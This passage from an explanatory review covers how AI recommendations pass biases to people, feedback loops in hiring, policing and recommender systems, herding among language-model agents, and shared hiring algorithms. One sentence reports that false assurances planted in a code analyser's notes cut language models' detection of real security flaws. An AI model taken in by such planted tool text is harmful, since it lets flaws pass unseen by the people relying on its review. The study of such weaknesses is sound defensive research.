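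In their Joint Research Centre study, Gaudeul and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whom the generic system influenced more. They write in one passage that it moved Italian professionals against Italian applicants more than it moved Germans, although the Italians had shown no such bias on their own, but a few pages later they write that it influenced Germans more. They also found that people's stated preferences had the same effect with or without AI, which suggests that the system shifted everyone's choices in one direction without making prejudiced people more prejudiced.

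### From faces to a neural network and back

Neither hiring experiment tested whether people learned bias from the recommendations, because Wilson and colleagues always put the job without advice first and Gaudeul and colleagues kept each professional in a single condition. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) is the best-known test, a set of experiments with 1,401 participants in total. In the main experiment, a small bias passes from people to a neural network and then to new people.

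In the opening stage, 50 people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time, a small bias (d = 0.34, where d is the difference in standard deviations). That share fell with practice, from 56.7% in the first block of trials to 51.9% in the rest.

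The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets, again evenly split. It classified 65.3% of them as sad, so the bias had grown from 3 points to 15. The same kind of network, trained on the true answers, was right 96% of the time and almost unbiased.

The bias grew because the human answers were noisy, with only 63% of them right. A network trained to match people's answers does best by leaning towards the more common answer when the picture gives little guidance. If the pictures gave no guidance and 53% of the answers were "sad", guessing "sad" 53% of the time would match 0.53² + 0.47² = 50.2% of the answers, but always saying "sad" would match 53%. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training networks on other sets of answers with the same 3-point bias. The network's bias stayed at 3 points when the answers were otherwise accurate, but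 it answered "sad" every time when they were otherwise random. Bias amplification of this kind should therefore be worst where past human judgments were least consistent, which is a concern for any system trained on old hiring decisions.

A new group of 50 people first did 150 trials alone and answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. In the next 300 trials, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could change their minds. When the network disagreed, they switched 32.7% of the time.

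Switching to the network's answer is copying, but the researchers also tracked the answers people gave before they saw its response to that set. These averaged 56.3% "sad" (d = 0.84), rising from 50.7% in the first block to 61.4% in the last. By the end, participants had moved about three-quarters of the way from an even split to the network's rate of "sad" answers, and were more biased than the people whose answers had trained it.

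To see whether people do this to one another, Glickman and Sharot repeated the experiment with people in place of the network. Fifty people studied the first group's answers and then judged new sets. They said "sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly more than the first group. Another 50 worked with these people's answers, and their own answers did not change significantly. For two further groups, the researchers swapped the labels, so that one group believed the network was a person and the other believed the people were an AI.

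| Source of the answers | What participants believed it was | Switched when it disagreed | Change in their own "sad" answers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 32.7% | +6.4 |
| Network | Person | 16.8% | +3.9 |
| People | AI | 31.8% | +2.5 |
| People | Person | 11.3% | +0.9 (not significant) |

The label had the most effect on switching, while the source had more effect on what people learned. But the comparison with the human chain was uneven, because that chain had much less bias to pass on (5 points, compared with the network's 15). The network passed on more bias in this task, but people may still learn biases from one another, and a group of colleagues with a strong shared prejudice could well pass it on.

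Glickman and Sharot call the result a feedback loop, but they tested only one round of it. They did not train a second network on the newly biased participants' answers, so the snowball effect they describe is an extrapolation.

### When the system is accurate

In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots on a screen were going to the right. They worked in turn with three algorithms: one that was always correct, one that overestimated by about 25 percentage points, and one that made errors of the same average size in random directions. They saw the algorithm's answer only after committing to their own estimate and deciding how much weight to give the algorithm.

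After 30 trials with the biased algorithm, participants overestimated by 2.7 points, up from 0.6 at the start (d = 0.28). The algorithm that made random errors did not bias them, and the accurate one reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5 (d = 0.32). Longer exposure increased the effects of both the biased and accurate algorithms. In follow-up groups of 50 people who worked with one algorithm for five blocks, the biased algorithm produced a bias of 5.0 points (d = 0.72) and the accurate one reduced errors by 3.6 points (d = 0.64).

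So the learning process that spreads a bias can also spread skill. People could not check the right answer and treated the algorithm as a source of information, which was sensible if they believed it was good at the task. A well-tested system could therefore make workers better at their jobs, and its quality matters even for the decisions they make without it.

People misjudged how much each algorithm had influenced them. They reported more influence from the accurate one than from the biased one, but the measured influence was about equal. Among the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, how much they reported relying on the AI was not significantly related to how often they followed it. Recruiters who insist that they have the final say, as those interviewed by Surati and colleagues did, may be sincere but wrong about how much the software has affected their judgment.

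The last of the main experiments used a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion, which drew White men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. One hundred people looked at photographs of six people of different races and genders and chose who was most likely to be a financial manager. After seeing the generated pictures for a second and a half each, they chose the White man 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead hardly changed. The difference between the groups was moderate (d = 0.46, p = 0.02).

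This is clearer evidence that the pictures influenced people's choices than that they caused errors. The face and dot tasks had right answers, but it is debatable how often someone should pick a White man in this task. The second test also came straight after the pictures, so some participants may simply have had them fresh in mind.

### After the system is gone

In the faces experiment, the network was present throughout, so people may have been trying to predict its answers. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) avoided this problem by later taking the AI away. Participants looked at images of dark and light cells and diagnosed a fictitious disease by a simple rule, such as "more dark cells means positive". A simulated AI gave the right answer for 50 of 60 images, but was always wrong on the ten with one mix of colours.

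In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those who used the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten critical images, compared with 0.7 for those who did not (d = 0.59). In the second, 199 people classified the 60 images with or without the AI, and then everyone classified 25 more without it. Those who had used the AI kept making its characteristic error. Participants knew the rule and could see the cells, so this is stronger evidence of a learned bias than a shift in how people read a blurred impression of 12 faces.

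The same team has since found the effect again in three new experiments with 616 participants in total. In Vicente and Matute (2026), *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, people who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed its errors less, and picked up less of its bias, than people who read that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about AI errors and biases also helped. But people who received the warning and used the AI still made more errors than people who worked without the AI. Whether the AI wrongly reported disease or wrongly ruled it out made no significant difference.

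These results and Glickman and Sharot's come from different laboratories and tasks, so it is fairly safe to conclude that people can absorb a system's bias within one sitting. It is much less clear how long they keep it. Vicente and Matute tested people's unaided decisions immediately after the aided ones, and Glickman and Sharot write that whether the effect lasts is still an open question.

Short online tasks could overstate or understate how much biased recommendations affect people's own decisions. Participants had only just learned the task, so unlike a recruiter with ten years of interviewing, they had no experience to weigh against the AI's recommendations. But a recruiter may also see a system's rankings every working day for years, with little feedback to correct any bias they pick up.

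The tasks also involved judging cells, dots and faces, which don't involve the beliefs people bring to decisions about race or gender. Those beliefs might make people resist a bias they find offensive, or absorb one that confirms what they already suspect. The experiment with pictures of financial managers comes closest to testing this, but it measured a stereotype rather than a decision about a person.

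There is slight evidence that this learning happens at work. Vicente and Matute describe a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had guessed the model's criteria and adopted them without meaning to. A study of one group cannot show how common this is, and adopting a model's criteria is harmful only if the criteria are bad.

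## How can a workflow reinforce its own errors?

People who absorb a system's bias carry it into their later decisions, and records can carry it too. When a recruiter follows bad advice and rejects a good applicant, the employer stores the rejection and may later use it to train a new version of the system. This training creates a feedback loop in which recommendations influence people's decisions, and the records of those decisions shape later recommendations.

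A workflow can reinforce its own errors even if no one retrains a model. If a caseworker investigates a family because of a high risk score, the investigation goes into the family's file and may raise the score when someone next calls about them. But in an automated workflow where a summary feeds a score and the score feeds a shortlist, a mistake in the summary damages the shortlist once. It reinforces itself only if the shortlist affects later summaries or scores.

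### The applicants nobody hired

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) uses three cases to explain how a decision can limit what data are collected. Employers seldom learn whether a rejected applicant would have done the job well, lenders never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, and police discover few crimes in streets they do not patrol.

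When a system's predictions decide who gets hired, and the employer sees outcomes only for those people, overestimates tend to get corrected while underestimates persist. Suppose an employer hires only from groups in which the system predicts that at least half of the applicants would do well. The system predicts 70% for graduates of one college, when the truth is 40%, and 40% for people with a career gap, when the truth is 70%. The employer hires 100 of the graduates, about 60 of them do badly, and the next version of the system lowers its prediction. The employer hires nobody with a career gap, so the next version has no new data about them and predicts 40% again.

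Overrides can supply the missing evidence. If recruiters override the system and hire 20 people with a career gap who are typical of the group, about 14 will do well, compared with the eight the system predicted. Over-reliance therefore does harm beyond the wrong decisions themselves, because it removes the evidence that could expose the error.

The same gap undermines tests of the system. If an employer checks the system's accuracy only against the people it hired, the test leaves out every wrongly rejected applicant. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) describes a similar problem with systems that recommend films or products. If an earlier algorithm influenced what people chose, a test on those choices favours new algorithms that resemble the old one.

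### Five types of loop

Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers on feedback loops and classified the loops by which part of the process the decision changes.

| Type of loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who applies or takes part next time | Members of a group that a college often rejects stop applying |
| Individual | The person's actual characteristics | News recommendations shift a reader's opinions |
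| Feature | The data that describe the person | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| Outcome | The result that the system predicts | A lender expects a default and charges more interest, which makes a default more likely |
| Machine-learning model | Which cases enter the training data | A hiring system receives performance data only on people the employer hired |

None of the five loops covers a change in the decision-maker, such as a recruiter absorbing a system's bias. A single decision can set off several loops. For example, refusing a loan can lower the applicant's ability to pay, keep the case out of the training data and discourage similar people from applying.

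Each type of loop needs a different remedy. An employer can fix the career-gap error by collecting data on people it would normally reject, but more data would not fix an outcome loop. If a borrower would have had a 12% chance of default at the normal interest rate but has a 20% chance at the higher one, the lender's prediction of 20% will look accurate in its records.

Feedback loops can also reduce a bias. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform that decides whether to recommend an item to each of 1,000 users. In one version, the platform began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. It gradually corrected the estimate using records of what users clicked on, and the bias was gone by 50,000 steps. In another version, users who got no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was larger. The less interested group shrank from 504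 users to 89.

A version with a machine-learning model in the loop produced both results at different speeds. The platform learned whether users were interested in an item only when it recommended the item to them. Its predictions soon became accurate for the group that received many recommendations, but took much longer to become accurate for the other group. Predictions for that second group eventually improved because random noise sometimes pushed one of its members above the threshold for a recommendation. Like the recruiters' overrides, these chance recommendations produced data that the platform's rule would otherwise have excluded.

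### Two districts with equal crime

Researchers have analysed the loop most closely in predictive policing, where software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen and directs patrols there. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the loop with an urn of coloured balls. Each ball represents a recorded crime, and its colour represents a district. Every day the police draw a ball at random, put it back, and patrol the matching district. If they discover a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

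Suppose that districts A and B have equal crime, and that a patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in either. Because of past policing, the record contains 60 crimes from A and 40 from B. The urn sends patrols to each district in proportion to its share of the record, so A gets 60% of them. The next discovery brings A's record to 61 out of 101 with a probability of 0.6, and leaves it at 60 out of 101 with a probability of 0.4. A's expected share is then

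(0.6 × 61 + 0.4 × 60) / 101 = 60%

The same calculation applies after every later discovery, so on average the bias stays the same, and the police never learn that the districts are equal, however much data they collect. In any single run of the model, A's share drifts away from 60% and settles at a level determined by chance. With a starting record of 60 and 40, A's long-run share lies between about 50% and 69% in 95% of runs. With 6 and 4, the range is about 30% to 86%, because each early discovery changes the share more when there are few records.

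A department that always patrols the district with the longer record does far worse. It never patrols B, so B's record stays at 40 while A's keeps growing, even if B has much more crime than A.

Ensign and colleagues also show that in the urn model, if a patrol has an 11% chance of discovering a crime in A and a 10% chance in B, A's share of patrols tends to 100%. A fair split, in proportion to these rates, would be roughly 52 to 48. The gap in rates could come from slightly more crime in A, or from officers who look slightly harder there.

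However, this can take a very long time. When A's record multiplies by k, B's multiplies by about k^(10/11), so A would need about 123,000 recorded crimes, up from 60, to go from 60% to 75% of the record. If the chance of a discovery were 20% in A and 10% in B, A would need only 240. The proportional model therefore gives good reason to worry about large differences between places, but much less about small ones.

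Ensign and colleagues propose changing the data that go into the forecasting software, but not the software itself, so that each discovery counts less in a district that police visit more often. In the two-district case, the department adds a discovered crime to the record with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. If A gets 60% of patrols and B gets 40%, discoveries in A happen 60% of the time and the department keeps 40% of them, while discoveries in B happen 40% of the time and it keeps 60%. Both records then grow at the same speed (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.4 × 0.6), and the old imbalance fades.

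| Where patrols go | Chance of a discovery in A and B | A's average share when the record reaches 1,000 crimes | A's average share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always to the longer record | 10% and 10% | 96% | 100% |
| In proportion to records | 10% and 10% | 60% | 60% |
| In proportion to records | 11% and 10% | 65% | 100% |
| In proportion, with the correction | 10% and 10% | 51% | 50% |
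| In proportion, with the correction | 11% and 10% | 53% | 52% |

The correction cannot help a department that never patrols B, because the department has no discoveries there to count. It also estimates only the rate at which patrols discover crime, which differs from the crime rate if officers search harder in one district.

Crimes that residents report enter the record regardless of where police patrol, so they weaken the feedback loop, but Ensign and colleagues found that they do not remove it without the correction. Reports are also biased, because people in some areas are less likely to call the police. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, which predicted too few crime hotspots in districts where victims seldom report.

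### Evidence from police departments

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, applied the published algorithm of PredPol, a large American predictive policing vendor, to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. Drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two mostly non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere in the city, but estimates based on a national health survey suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly. The algorithm would have exposed Black residents to targeted policing at about twice the rate of White residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal in the two groups.

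Lum and Isaac simulated the loop day by day through 2011. They added 20% to the recorded crimes wherever the algorithm sent police and fed the result into the next forecast. The algorithm's predictions for the targeted places rose further and further above those for the rest of the city.

The simulation shows what would follow if patrols discovered 20% more crime, but that figure is an assumption. The Markup (2021), a news outlet that investigates technology, also points out that the study did not use any forecasts PredPol had made for a police force. The comparison with drug use assumes that people commit drug crimes where they live, as Lum explains in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group.

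The choice of drug crime matters most because drug users seldom report themselves, so the police record depends heavily on where officers look. PredPol's customers, however, mainly used it for crimes such as burglary, which victims report. The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) reports an analysis of 5.9 million real PredPol forecasts that found persistent differences in race and income between the neighbourhoods the software targeted and the others. A feedback loop could have caused these differences, but so could differences in reported crime that existed before the software.

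The best-known field test is a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed its arrest records in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* Every day, officers received a map with 20 target areas, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. An algorithm chose the areas on 249 days and a human analyst chose them on 261 days, and the officers did not know which. The shares of arrests by racial and ethnic group did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day (p = 0.70).

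Arrests in the target areas roughly doubled when the algorithm chose the areas. Those areas also had more crime, and arrests per crime were no higher in two divisions and lower in the third. Total arrests in each division stayed about the same or fell slightly.

The trial is good evidence that replacing analysts with this software did not immediately change who got arrested, but it was a weak test of the feedback loop. Analysts may have been just as biased as the algorithm, so the comparison would show no difference. The algorithm used only burglary, car theft and theft from cars, and patrols have little influence on which of these crimes are recorded. Algorithm days and analyst days were also mixed together in the same divisions, so a slow drift in the records would probably have affected both. The Markup reports that the researchers were PredPol's founders. Brantingham and colleagues themselves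 warn that there may be reason for pessimism if a department uses data on arrests, or on crimes that officers can choose whether to pursue.

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023), a working paper, came closer to measuring the loop's first link, the effect of patrols on recorded crime. In November 2019, an American city of more than a million people added two types of burglary to the data that PredPol used, which changed the squares on the patrol maps. PredPol kept calculating in the background which squares it would have chosen without the change. Jabri could then compare squares that police had been told to patrol with similar squares that police were never shown.

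Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about three incidents per 1,000 squares. Weaker evidence suggested that they also increased recorded traffic incidents. Deterring burglary would shrink the local record and move the next forecast elsewhere, so the loop would correct itself. Traffic offences uncovered by patrols would instead add to the record and attract more patrols to the same area. Jabri therefore argues that whether the loop corrects or reinforces itself depends on which crimes a department feeds into the software.

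Jabri also found that patrols widened racial disparities in arrests, because arrests of White people fell for serious violent crime and, it seems, because arrests of Black people rose for traffic incidents. This is compatible with the Los Angeles result, since Jabri compared patrolled squares with unpatrolled ones, while the trial compared two ways of choosing where to patrol.

Police forces can also create feedback loops without predictive software. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore with predictive models and with traditional hotspot policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes. Both developed bias through feedback. The predictive models were more accurate and, on average, less biased over the 300 days, but their bias grew faster, so they might do worse in the long run. In some versions, patrols drifted towards White neighbourhoods. A department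 therefore cannot assume that its loop will repeat Oakland's pattern, or that giving up the software will end the loop.

### Films, music and shopping

Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, produce much more data about people's reactions than police or employers do, but only for the items they show. Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users who each chose one item per round, with ten new items added each round. Users multiplied how much they expected to like an item by a weight of n^(−0.8), where n was its place in the ranking, so they would pick the tenth item over the first only if they expected to like it more than six times as much.

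In a simulation of a recommendation system, retraining the system on users' choices made their behaviour more alike, and more cycles of retraining strengthened the effect. The extra similarity did not increase users' enjoyment, and those who benefited least from the system became the most like everyone else. However, the simulated users already knew, on average, 98% of how much they would enjoy each item. Real people know far less about a film they have not seen, so recommendations are more useful to them.

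In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) ran three recommendation algorithms for 20 rounds, starting from a million real ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people. In each round, simulated users picked films from their recommendations, and the algorithm retrained on the data with those choices added. Popular films took up a growing share of the recommendations, and fewer of the films in the catalogue were recommended to anyone.

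The mechanism is simple. If the data contain D ratings, users add K more, and the recommended films are more popular than the average in the data by θ, then the average popularity in the data rises by

K·θ / (D + K)

If each of the 6,040 users adds one film with 500 more ratings than the average, the average rises by only about three ratings. But the next round starts from the higher average, so the small increases accumulate.

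The effect was strongest for women, who made up 28% of the users. Their recorded tastes moved further from their starting point than men's did, and towards the population average, which men's ratings dominated. Mansoury and colleagues stress that the records changed but people's real tastes might not have.

In both simulations, the design guaranteed some narrowing. Mansoury's users chose only from their recommendations, with odds set by the ranking alone, so they could not override the system by searching for a film it had missed. Chaney's users did see new items outside the recommendations, but in the same way under every system.

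Tests on live platforms could show whether real users narrow their choices too, but the published ones mostly do not measure this. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) reviews studies of ways to reduce bias from feedback loops. It accepted only studies that ran several rounds of retraining or a live test, and 24 of the 347 papers screened qualified. The live tests, which gave different groups of real users different versions of a system, mostly measured performance, such as how often people clicked. A rise in clicks suggests that a platform can adopt a correction without losing engagement, but it does not show whether users see a wider or fairer selection. It is therefore plausible that feedback in consumer recommenders narrows people's choices, but the evidence comes mainly from simulations.

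### Language models that follow one another

A loop can also form among AI systems with no person involved. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this with 168,480 agents based on 13 language models. Each agent had a persona with its own musical tastes. It saw the titles of 48 new AI-generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

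For each model, Hashemi and colleagues created 17 separate "worlds". In one, 1,440 agents chose independently. In eight others, 720 agents took turns and saw how many recommendations each song had received, with the titles in random order. In the remaining eight, the most recommended songs also appeared at the top of the list. They based the design on Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs, and used its data for comparison.

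They measured herding by how far the songs' shares of recommendations moved away from those in the independent world. If p(i) is song i's share when agents see the counts, and q(i) is its share when they do not, the measure is

D = Σ p(i) · log[p(i) / q(i)]

The measure is zero when the shares are identical. On average, the language models' figure was about nine times the human figure when the songs were in random order, and about four times when they were ordered by popularity. With the ordered list, GPT-5's figure was close to the human one, while that of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, was more than eight times as high.

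The cascades were also hard to predict, because a few early choices could decide which songs won. For all 13 models, with the ordered list, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than the song's appeal in the independent world did. Cascades among models that do not reason step by step before answering were more than twice as unpredictable as those among people, while cascades among reasoning models were only slightly more unpredictable than those among people.

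Cascades among people tended to correct themselves. In 15 of the 16 human worlds where participants saw download counts, the second half of the choices matched the songs' independent appeal better than the first half. Some of the language-model worlds moved closer to independent appeal and others moved further away, and with the ordered list the average change was near zero. The language-model worlds might have corrected themselves in a longer run.

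The errors may have gone uncorrected partly because the agents got little evidence about the songs they passed over, just as a workflow gets little evidence about the applicants it rejects. Agents could recommend only the songs they had opened, and they saw the counts when choosing what to open, so they seldom opened a good song with a low count. When agents could open 12 songs instead of four, herding and unpredictability both fell but did not disappear.

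The comparison with people is rough, because the Music Lab participants listened to songs by real bands and could try as many as they liked, while the agents read lyrics and opened a fixed number. Each world contained copies of a single model, and there was no correct song to choose, so the experiment does not show how often a varied team of agents would settle on a factual mistake. More capable models herded less, which suggests that the strongest current models would do better than most of those in the experiment. A workflow that uses small, cheap models for routine steps would benefit less from that progress.

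Adding a model to check another tool's output does not reliably stop errors from spreading. Liu and Gao (2026) found in *Trusting the Tool* that false assurances in a code analyser's notes reduced language models' detection of real security flaws by up to 19 percentage points.

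## What happens when many organisations rely on the same system?

When organisations buy the same software, one flaw can harm all of them at once, even if they never exchange any data. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse on average even when it has no special flaw and is more accurate than the people it replaces.

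### How a more accurate ranking can lead to worse hires

In their two-firm model, chance decides which firm hires first, and the other takes the highest-ranked candidate who is left.

Suppose three candidates are worth 200, 100 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. Recruiters rank them imperfectly. The correct order is the most likely ranking, and each pair of candidates in the wrong order halves a ranking's probability. This is the Mallows model, one of those that Kleinberg and Raghavan analyse. Recruiters therefore put the best candidate first 57.1% of the time.

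If both firms use one such ranking, the second firm hires the runner-up, who is worth 100 on average. If the second firm's recruiters make a new ranking, no more accurate than the first, their hire is worth 105.4 on average. The two rankings have the same top candidate 43% of the time, in which case the second firm gets a runner-up either way. When the top candidates differ, the second firm can hire its own first choice, who is worth 9.5 more on average than its runner-up. The new ranking also gives the best candidate another chance, so the probability that neither firm hires them falls from 14.3% to 11.6%. A single employer filling two similar posts could gain in the same way by ranking the remaining candidates again after the first hire.

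Now a vendor offers both firms an algorithm that puts the best candidate first 59.8% of the time.

| Who uses the algorithm | Average value of the hire, firm 1 | Average value of the hire, firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 124.1 | 124.1 |
| Firm 1 only | 127.7 | 122.9 |
| Both firms | 123.6 | 123.6 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does. If the other firm relies on its recruiters, switching raises the value of the average hire from 124.1 to 127.7. If the other firm has already switched, switching too raises the value from 122.9 to 123.6. So both firms adopt it, and both end up with slightly worse hires than if neither had. The best candidate now goes unhired 12.7% of the time, compared with 11.6% when each firm used its own recruiters. Neither firm would find the cause in its own records, which would correctly show that the algorithm ranks candidates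 better than its recruiters do.

The loss in this example is only 0.5%, and it occurs only if the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. If the algorithm is less accurate, at least one firm would do better to keep its recruiters, and if it is more accurate, the firms hire better people than before even though they share it. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one example with a loss of about 4%, and show that in extreme cases the shared algorithm can turn a gain from hiring into a loss. However, they also show that under some assumptions about how rankings go wrong, sharing has no effect or even helps. The theorem therefore proves that this harm is possible under ordinary conditions, but it gives little reason to expect the harm to be large, especially once an algorithm is much better than recruiters.

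### Rejected everywhere

Applicants can lose far more than firms when employers rely on the same model. If ten employers screen independently and each rejects 41.8% of applicants, about 0.016% of people who apply to all ten are rejected by all of them. If all ten employers use one model, that share rises to 41.8%.

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that an employer who uses an arbitrary rule, such as interviewing only people with purple shoelaces, does not normally wrong the applicants it rejects, because employers have no general duty to choose well and the applicants can try elsewhere. The rule becomes a moral problem when it governs a large part of the job market, because it then shuts people out of a broad range of opportunities for no good reason. This can happen even if the system passes the usual fairness tests, since a model can select equal shares of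 men and women and still misjudge the same person at every firm. Creel and Hellman therefore propose making decisions less uniform, for example by adding some randomness to the selection, instead of trying to remove every arbitrary criterion.

Their argument depends on the criteria being arbitrary, or is at least stronger when they are. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, object to severe bottlenecks even when the test is good. They describe an imaginary society in which a contest for warriors is the only way to succeed. However fair the contest is, people with other talents have no chance. Few people would accept such a society, but hiring software is a much milder case because employers in different trades look for different things.

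Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure of the problem. They divide the share of people who fail everywhere by the share who would fail everywhere if the decisions were independent:

H = (observed share who fail everywhere) / (product of the separate failure rates)

An H of 1 means that failures coincide no more often than chance would predict. In the example with ten employers and one model, H is about 2,600.

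They also tested how much systems have to share before their failures coincide. On three standard datasets, training models on the same data reliably made them fail the same people more often. Building different models on one foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks) had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it. An employer therefore cannot tell from a vendor's name alone whether its screening system duplicates a competitor's.

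### Four million applications through one vendor

Measuring systemic rejection requires tracking the same applicants across employers, which a single employer's records do not allow. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, used data from pymetrics, a company that assesses job applicants for other firms. The data cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The agreement with the researchers gave pymetrics no power to edit or block the research.

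Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in that role from random people in its database. The classifier then scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, its models turned down 41.8% of applications. These classifiers used data from games, so the results do not show how language models that read résumés would behave.

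The researchers found 42 models that served more than one company, but very few people applied to two companies that used the same one. More often, different models scored an applicant on the same evidence, because twelve of the games were common to every position and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position rejected 41.8% of applicants independently, the figures would be 3.1% and 0.016%. The study uses a more careful baseline, based on each position's actual rejection rate. For ten applications, the baseline is how often ten different applicants chosen at random, one for each position, would all be rejected. The observed rate of systemic rejection was higher than this baseline for every number of applications, and the difference was statistically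 significant (p < 0.001).

Ten independent screeners would produce the same 4% figure if each rejected 72% of applicants. For four applications, the equivalent rejection rate is 56%. The increase from 56% to 72% suggests that the applicants who keep failing are increasingly those whom most of the models score badly. But the models were far from identical, since 4% is well below 41.8%.

The excess is harder to interpret, because Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were. Ten competent employers deciding independently would also tend to reject the same weak candidates, which would put the rate above the baseline. People who get a job stop applying, so weak candidates may be more common among people with ten applications than among people with one.

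Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an experiment by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants whom every company ignored matched the independence baseline (p = 0.69). Bommasani's team takes this as a sign that the excess at pymetrics comes from centralised assessment. But Kline's team designed the résumés to be equally appealing, apart from details such as name, age and club memberships. With so little difference in quality for employers to agree about, their decisions would look independent even if recruiters agree a good deal about real applicants. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of a shared vendor from ordinary agreement about who is qualified.

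#### Racial disparities that an average hides

The findings on race do not depend on that question. US regulators suspect adverse impact when an employer selects people from one group at less than 80% of the rate for the most-selected group and when the difference is too large to be due to chance.

| Group | Share recommended, all positions together | Positions with adverse impact against the group |
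|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 10.6% |

With all positions pooled, the models recommended Black applicants at 90% of the rate for White applicants, which passes the test. Earlier research by pymetrics had reported the same. But the legal guidance applies to each job separately, and about one in ten positions disadvantaged Black applicants. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black people, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. Positions with adverse impact against Asian applicants received 14.7% of all applications from Asian people. If the models for both sets of positions had recommended each group at the rate of the most-selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward.

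The disparities arose even though the games contain no names or photographs and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. Only 40% of applicants stated their race, so the true numbers are probably higher. Adverse impact can prompt an investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law. The researchers could not tell whether a fairer model would have worked as well. An auditor who looks only at a vendor's average results across employers can miss that many of its models are unfair.

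#### What if people applied more widely?

Because the models always give the same output for the same input, the researchers could find out what would have happened if people had applied for other jobs. They asked pymetrics to run 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models, and got results for 939. Even the least successful of these applicants would have been recommended by 52 models, or about 11%.

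Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also simulated a more realistic search. For each person, they considered only the models that had assessed other people with overlapping applications, an average of 145 models. Applicants had to apply to 25 positions to bring the share rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent. Finding a job would take more applications, because a recommendation only gets an application in front of a recruiter.

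Many people already seem to be sending more applications. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' summary of their study, reports that applications for entry-level jobs have nearly tripled since 2022. Applying more widely is a sensible defence for one applicant, but when everyone does it, recruiters have more to read and a stronger reason to let software do the screening.

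It is not fully clear how often a pymetrics rejection was final. The researchers treat "do not recommend" as a rejection because positions drew an average of 2,404 applications each, too many for people to review. That is plausible, but they did not see the employers' decisions.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Employers who screen with language models can choose among many suppliers, but different models often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random guesses among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On another set of questions, mostly with ten options, the researchers compared 349 models. When two of these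 models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

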